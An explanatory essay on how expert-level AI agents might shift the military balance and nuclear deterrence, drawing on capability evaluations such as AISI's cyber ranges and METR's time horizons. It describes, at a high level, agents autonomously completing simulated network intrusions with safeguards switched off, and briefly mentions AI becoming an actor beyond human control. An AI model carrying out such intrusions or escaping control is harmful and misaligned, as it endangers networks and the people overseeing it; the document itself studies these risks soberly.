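# Powerful AI, the military balance and the case that states would deploy highly capable agents for defence

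## The argument and the terms it uses

Over the past few years scholars, security officials and AI companies have begun to ask what would happen between states if AI could do the work of trained researchers. One answer is an argument in three steps. It concerns AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that take actions on a computer (searching, writing code, running it, trying again) instead of only replying to questions. The steps are:

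1. AI agents able to do the work of researchers with doctorates could change which states can win, resist or deter a war.
2. A state that expects such a change to favour a rival could be tempted to attack or sabotage the rival before the change arrives.
3. Fear of being left exposed could lead many governments to deploy such agents for their own protection, even while they doubt that the agents are reliable.

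Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. If agents transform weapons research but every major power gets them within a few months of the rest, the first claim holds and no state has much reason to strike. The second claim depends on what leaders expect, and leaders can be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that worries about a disarming first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if those worries were unfounded. The third claim needs neither of the others, because a government that sees criminals using agents to break into its networks has a reason to run its own agents regardless of the military balance. The first two claims don't imply the third either, since a government might prefer some exposure to handing its networks to software it does not trust.

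All three claims also use the word "could", which makes them easy to accept but not very informative until someone states how likely each one is and under what conditions.

### States, force and deterrence

No authority stands above states, so a government that fears its neighbour has nobody to call who is both able and obliged to help. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler, not disorder. Anarchy gives a state reason to care about what a rival will be able to do in ten years, because nobody can hold the rival to its current good intentions. It also produces the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of one country taking over the world with AI could set off an intense security dilemma.

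The military balance is how states compare in their ability to win, resist or deter the use of force. Counting tanks gives a poor estimate of it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance more than particular weapons did. One example is the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation that let ships determine their longitude and soon exposed previously safe nations to European navies. AI is harder to count than ships because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rival governments may therefore each conclude that they would win.

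Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing it that an attack would not be worth making. A state can do this by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which makes the attacker suffer afterwards. Both depend on what the opponent believes. A defence has no deterrent effect if the opponent doesn't know about it, and a threat stops working once the opponent thinks it has found a way around it, even if the opponent is wrong.

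Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening punishment, which requires a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. A country that kept all its missiles in known silos might lose them in a first strike, and a rival might be tempted to launch one. Submarines reduce this risk because they are hard to find. Research agents would matter to nuclear strategy if they sped up the science of finding them. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A century of progress would then take a decade, and would be complete before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment. They give no evidence that sensing research can go that fast.

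### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The parts of the argument come from different writers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of one state dominating the rest through AI, or losing control of it, calls for a new security regime. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a small early lead could become decisive. Rendall and colleagues share the fear of war over shifting power, but add the danger that humanity loses control of the AI, and so conclude that the United States should not race.

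The doubters include the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash question how readily states would launch preventive attacks, and Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani question whether AI will undo nuclear deterrence.

The three-step argument starts from AI less capable than superintelligence, the subject of much of this debate. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

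### What an expert-level agent is

An expert-level agent is an AI system that carries out, with little guidance, computer-based research or analysis that normally needs someone with a doctorate. Suppose an engineer asks why a radar keeps losing small targets. The agent would read the literature, write and run a simulation, drop the explanations that fail, and days or weeks later give an answer that a specialist would accept. Its owner could also start a thousand copies, each on a different problem.

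*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, builds its analysis on this last feature. To identify abilities that should trigger strong safety measures, Karnofsky asked what risks would follow if a system matched a given type of human expert and people could copy it, run it at scale and hand it to many users. He pictured the system as a remote worker that can converse, plan, write code and use the internet, but cannot do anything that depends on physical presence or personal relationships, such as spying in person. His question is useful because it covers risks that can come from the number of copies, even if no single copy is cleverer than a good human specialist.

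Running the copies costs money, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), two thirds of the company's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. A state's supply of expert-level agents would therefore depend heavily on its computing power, and much less on how many doctorates its universities award.

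A chatbot that passes doctoral examinations does not meet the definition. Exam questions are short, supply most of what the candidate needs and have known answers, while a research problem may have none of these features. Karnofsky makes the same point about weapons: a model that can answer questions about chemical or biological agents is far short of one that can reliably guide an amateur through making them. He proposed testing for that ability with harmless tasks of equal difficulty, but warned that even passing such a test would not fully show what a model could do in the real world.

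Superintelligence goes well beyond the definition. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above frogs or fieldmice, whereas an expert-level agent need not outperform any competent specialist. Expert-level agents might still lead to superintelligence. If they became expert at AI research, they might do most of the work of improving AI, and each improvement might speed up the next. Researchers disagree about whether this process, called an intelligence explosion, will happen, but the first step of the argument does not depend on it.

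### How close systems were in late 2026

The best-known measure of agents' ability is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

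p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a and b are estimated for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The figure does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

By the spring of 2026 the test could no longer measure the strongest agents reliably. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it solves. But of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took a person eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

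The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in them could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Equal steps on the scale may also not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

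On 20 November, METR replaced its old time horizon plot with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially while judgment lags. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

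Evidence from inside the AI companies is closer to real work, though the companies mostly supply it themselves. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first post under that title, announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. In November OpenAI estimated that, between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, the company cautions that some of that rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. In October the agents still failed to finish nearly two-thirds of the longer tasks on their own, so they are useful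 but not reliable enough to run a research programme unsupervised.

Agents can complete only much shorter tasks when they must succeed more reliably. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart predict tasks more than thirty times as long. The comparison is not quite fair, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider may do the same job up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times.

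Anthropic's experience suggests faster progress. A METR study, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, used largely as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders cannot check this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

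The most direct test of the definition comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further computing power for experiments and unrestricted web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

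The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of the model credit, and responded to criticism by adding caveats when they should have changed their approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers is a tiny sample, the graders knew that a machine had written them, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, but neither paper came close to succeeding.

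None of these systems meets the definition across research in general. They do best where a computer can check the result. Pruet and colleagues call it a lesson of recent history that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, will solve any problem whose success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. That may be too strong, but it suggests that military effects would appear first in tasks with clear measures of success. For example, an agent trying to break into a computer network learns at once whether the attempt worked. There is no such test for whether a new theory of submarine detection deserves five years of work.

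## How expert-level agents could shift the military balance

Armed forces employ many people who work mostly at desks, searching software for flaws, reading intercepted messages, planning supply routes and designing radars. Expert-level agents would make this work cheap and plentiful, but a state would gain military power from it only if it also had the other things the work requires, such as data, test ranges or factories. Its advantage would also depend on how soon its rivals got equally good agents.

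### Two schemes for sorting the effects

Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior national security figures for their OpenAI paper, describe three pathways by which AI could change relations between states:

- It could change how well states and smaller groups can project force, and therefore whom they can deter.
- It could change which resources make a state powerful. Computing power might become one of them.
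- It could change how well a state understands its rivals and adapts to them, and how long it can keep its own secrets.

They decline to predict when any of this will happen.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, sorts much the same ground by what could go wrong. Mitre works at RAND, an American research organisation, and gave the paper as testimony to a Senate subcommittee. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which is a broader notion than an expert-level agent. He asks what the US government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. His five problems are:

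1. A "wonder weapon" might appear suddenly, for instance a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
2. A systemic shift might alter the balance of power as militaries adopt AGI at scale. It might help those who hide against those who search, or make large numbers of weapons count for more than precise ones.
3. People without expertise might get step-by-step help in making dangerous weapons.
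4. An AI system might become an independent actor in world affairs, beyond human control.
5. The race to build AGI might itself cause instability, because states act on what they think a rival is about to gain.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are the most directly relevant to the military balance. A wonder weapon would have to work at the first serious attempt, against an opponent who has prepared for something like it. A systemic shift does not depend on a successful first attempt, but it happens only as fast as armies reorganise.

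### Why some routes would be faster than others

How soon agents affect the military balance depends on how much of a task is thinking. In a hypothetical ten-year weapons programme, design takes four years, and testing and production take six. If agents made design ten times faster, it would take 0.4 years and the whole programme 6.4. Even if design were instant, the programme would still take six years.

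Now suppose a software project lasts two years and 90% of it is cognitive work. The same agents cut 1.8 years of work to 0.18 and leave the other 0.2 years alone, so the project takes 0.38 years, or about four and a half months. In general, if a task takes time T, a share f of it is cognitive, and agents do that share s times faster, the new time is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

With identical agents, the weapons programme becomes about 1.6 times faster and the software project more than five times faster.

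The calculation is crude. Agents might also shorten testing by replacing some live trials with simulations. If they cut the six years of testing by a third, the programme would take 4.4 years. But if a design office produces ten candidate weapons instead of one, all ten will have to queue for the same test range.

Cyber operations may shift first. Breaking into a computer network, like the software project, is mostly a matter of reading, reasoning and writing code, and attackers get quick feedback.

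### Cyber operations

An attacking agent would map a network, look for a weakness, write code to exploit it and move from one machine to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far agents get through these steps without human help. It tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack does no harm.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with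 16 for the next best model. The range was an easy target, though, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A newer version of the same model soon did better, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

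AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, in which AISI had arranged weaknesses into a route for the attacker, Zero Energy has no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

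| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

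Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a million dollars would buy nearly 6,000 runs. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. That is much closer to research than to following a recipe. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, failed to produce conference papers. One difference is that in Zero Energy the agent could always find out whether an idea had worked.

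The test had serious gaps. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test provides little evidence that they could get in from outside. No security team was monitoring the range, so the agents' ability to stay hidden wasn't tested. A military attacker would need to do both, and might also have to keep its access secret for months until a war began. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

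Tests on real products also show large gains, though success is more limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

Some effect is already visible in real attacks. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous tools to break into organisations and disrupt them. The attackers mostly exploited simple weaknesses such as guessable passwords, though much faster, and found no new vulnerabilities. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a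 cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Defenders can use the same agents to find their own flaws, so better attacks need not leave a country weaker overall.

### Intelligence analysis

An agent in an intelligence agency could translate and cross-reference everything the agency collects, and reread old reports whenever a new one arrived. Pruet and colleagues ask whether agents could also use what a rival leaves in the open to work out what it is hiding. They separate social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting about going to war, from technological secrets, such as a physics trick used in a weapon. A clever enough outsider can rediscover a technological secret without stealing anything. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature.

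An intelligence agency that uses expert-level agents still needs satellites, intercepts and informants, because reasoning can't recover a fact that left no trace. It also needs some protection against rivals who plant false evidence. Because there is little to build, analysts could notice a difference within months of the agency letting agents read its files. Finding out whether the analysis has improved would take much longer, since an analyst may wait years to learn whether a judgment about a rival's intentions was right, and may never learn. Forecasting questions offer a partial check, and Pruet and colleagues cite research in which AI predicted world events about as accurately as experts. But public questions with known closing dates are easier to answer than most of the questions an agency has.

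### Operational planning

A planning agent would compare thousands of ways to move troops, fuel and ammunition. Pruet and colleagues argue that the benefit of looking further ahead can come in jumps, because some moves are traps that look attractive and turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose a port seems the best place to unload supplies until the seventh decision, when the enemy cuts the only road out. A staff that can look five or six decisions ahead will still use the port, because it has to look seven ahead to see the danger. A lead in computing power might therefore seem useless for a while and then suddenly let one side set traps that the other can't see.

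Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. His example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived its enemies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had seen through this sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

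Agents would also need accurate records of a force's own stocks and vehicles, and commanders willing to act on their advice. An early effect is most likely in logistics, because a military can easily check whether fuel arrived. A military could use agents to plan campaigns just as early, but would struggle to tell before a war whether the plans were good.

### Weapons research

In weapons research, agents would simulate designs, search for new materials and propose experiments. Pruet and colleagues list several advances that could upset the military balance, including coatings that hide aircraft from radar, denser batteries for drones, sensors that might find submarines, and mathematics that breaks encryption. The physical items need laboratories, prototypes and trials, so developing them would resemble the ten-year programme. A programme like that begun in 2027 would finish in 2033 instead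 of 2037 if agents made design ten times faster.

Codebreaking is the exception. An agent that found a quick way to break a widely used cipher might let its owner read messages almost at once, while everyone else would need years to replace the cipher.

How much AI speeds up science in general is disputed. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down, because researchers may keep incorrect theories for longer if AI can use them to make good predictions. There are few measurements to settle this. AISI found that models answer biology questions far better than people with doctorates, but cautions that knowledge alone doesn't match the help a doctoral researcher gives in a laboratory.

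### Industrial output

Agents could plan factories, schedule production and write the software that runs machines. They could also look for ways to reduce dependence on scarce materials. The Haber-Bosch process reduced Germany's need for natural saltpetre to make explosives, and Pruet and colleagues cite it as a discovery that slowly unsettled alliances and power structures. Researchers now use AI to look for alternatives to rare earth elements.

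But someone still has to mine the ore, build the machines, supply the electricity and hire the workers. Agents would probably take many years to affect industrial output, longer than for the other effects in this section, and there is little evidence that they would raise it much. The effect could still matter a great deal in a long war. Weisiger expects major powers to destroy each other's equipment so fast that a military using AGI would need constant replacements. Its factories would then limit what its AGI could achieve.

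### Adoption, imitation and political results

Even a state with excellent agents may fail to use them. A defence ministry has to buy computing power, connect agents to classified networks, retrain its staff and decide who may approve the agents' proposals. Mitre draws on Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), to argue that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to assimilate AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. They add that it makes little difference whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten, because security institutions take longer than that to change. But slow adoption steadies the balance only if every state is slow, because one that reorganised quickly could pull ahead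 of rivals with equally good models.

Rivals can also catch up by imitation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Two Chinese open-weight models released in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full-length run on a cyber range also cost less with the open models: an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

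AISI warns that open models may not repeat the more recent jumps in closed ones, but Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the ability shown on Zero Energy during 2027. Espionage could close the gap even faster, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. A thief would avoid the cost of training the model but would still have to pay for the computers to run it.

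Whether a six-month lead matters depends on the route. If a rival started the same ten-year weapons programme six months after the leader, with the same agents, its weapon would enter service only six months later, even though the leader would have finished its design before the rival began. In cyber operations, six months could be enough to search a great many networks and leave hidden access behind. Rivals' ability to copy the leader is therefore a good reason to expect stability in ships and aircraft, but a weaker one in cyber.

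Military success also has to produce a political result. Weisiger observes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet could not impose its preferred form of government on either. He thinks AGI might even harden resistance, because people may distrust a message more if they suspect it is AGI propaganda. He expects every battlefield innovation to provoke countermeasures, as drones in Ukraine have led both sides to use jamming and netting. He finds large gains most plausible in cyber operations, but points out that even Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, and that an AGI cannot reliably reach systems with no network connection.

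These points are strong arguments against a wonder weapon that wins a war between major powers, but weaker arguments against a systemic shift. Weisiger himself expects the gap between militaries that use AI well and those that don't to keep growing. A state can also gain a lot without conquest, for example by making a smaller neighbour doubt its ability to defend itself.

### Why AI strength is hard to count

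Testers are having trouble keeping up with what AI agents can do. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 and requiring 80% reliability. Lyptus Research, which ran a similar study with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. By May the best models were solving nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure how good they were.

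AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong even though AISI had direct access to the models and months to prepare. A foreign intelligence service judging the same models would usually have much less information.

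A model's score also depends on how many tokens its owner lets it use. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates these trends, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a figure. Scores can also change between versions with the same name, as when Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones. An observer who knows which model a rival owns may therefore still badly misjudge what it can do.

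Measuring computing power would help somewhat in assessing the military balance, and Pruet and colleagues propose two measures. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can sustain AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity being ready. A country whose chips are scattered among private firms might be able to sustain high output but be slow to mobilise it. Neither measure would show whether the country's officers could use the results, or what its agents had already discovered, since a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is working on.

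It is also hard to tell which agents are military. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need deep access to a country's commercial and military secrets, which few governments would allow.

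Rivals can misjudge the balance even when it has not changed. Suppose two states have equally good agents. Both will think they are ahead if each compares its own best private results with the other's public models, or behind if each assumes the worst about whatever it cannot see. The advice leaders get may not help. Retired general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

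In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Sarah Kreps thinks a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the greatest danger, and that faster and more open development could make states safer by shortening it. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt that faster development would help. Faster progress in 2026 made its tests obsolete sooner and left it less sure of what the newest models could do.

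## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A state with far better weapons than its rival still has to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war. A way to destroy or block Russia's missiles would change this, but better tanks and aircraft would not.

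### What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a lead large enough for complete world domination, and notes that this depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A state that can defeat every foreign army but can't stop a rival from destroying its cities has a large lead, but not a decisive strategic advantage.

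*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction. It uses "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. It uses "strategic monopoly" for power that would also cancel those deterrents.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a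 higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea can hold out against much stronger countries because its leader cares more about keeping power than they care about removing him.

An ordinary lead in AI would still matter a great deal. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect a country with superior AI to win proxy wars, where its rivals can't credibly threaten a nuclear strike. They think that if the United States fell behind, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

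In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. They add that the leading state might not gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions, including how intelligent the AI would have to be and whether destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough.

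### The case that AI could provide one

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of drones the size of mice would slip behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion. He supports these claims mostly with historical analogies and gives little engineering detail.

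Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more modest and detailed case. He argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

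In Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold. The tenfold fall he predicts would only bring it down to the price of the missile, and the rival could add decoys for much less. Even a tenfold fall would take more than automating research and administration, which make up roughly half to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites. If agents did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. He thinks parts could also become much cheaper. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

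Winter-Levy and Lalwani identify three ways an attacker could remove a second-strike capability. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the network that carries the order to retaliate, or it could shoot down the missiles after launch.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers mostly have to listen for them, but the ocean distorts sound and is getting noisier, while submarines are getting quieter. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

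AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence from many instruments, such as sonar, magnetic detectors that sense steel hulls, and satellites that look for faint surface wakes. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites. Other satellites would carry lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Because satellites would give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

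A state could respond by jamming the sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could move into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, out of reach of an enemy navy. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

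The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, even this tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine.

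AI's main benefit to an attacker is speed. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour, and an attack arrives an hour later. Ignoring roads and terrain, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If faster analysis cuts the delay to 15 minutes, the area shrinks to about 490 square kilometres, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. But if the launcher drives twice as fast, the area is four times larger.

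Most of the countermeasures are cheap, and a state doesn't need advanced AI to use them. It can build decoys, put netting over roads and move its launchers under cloud or at night, although radar satellites would make darkness and cloud less useful. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites.

### Nuclear command

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect launches, ground radars and mobile command posts. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network and the hardest to assess.

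Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network, so an attacker would have to target the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon proposes air-gapping these systems more thoroughly, which means cutting them off from outside networks, and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. AISI's Zero Energy test is a poor guide here, because its agents began with the kind of connection that an air gap is meant to prevent. An attacker who did get in would also risk being discovered, and the intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear war.

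Even a successful intrusion might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected that the leadership was gone. Fearon also expects the victim to repair a disabled network, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government first.

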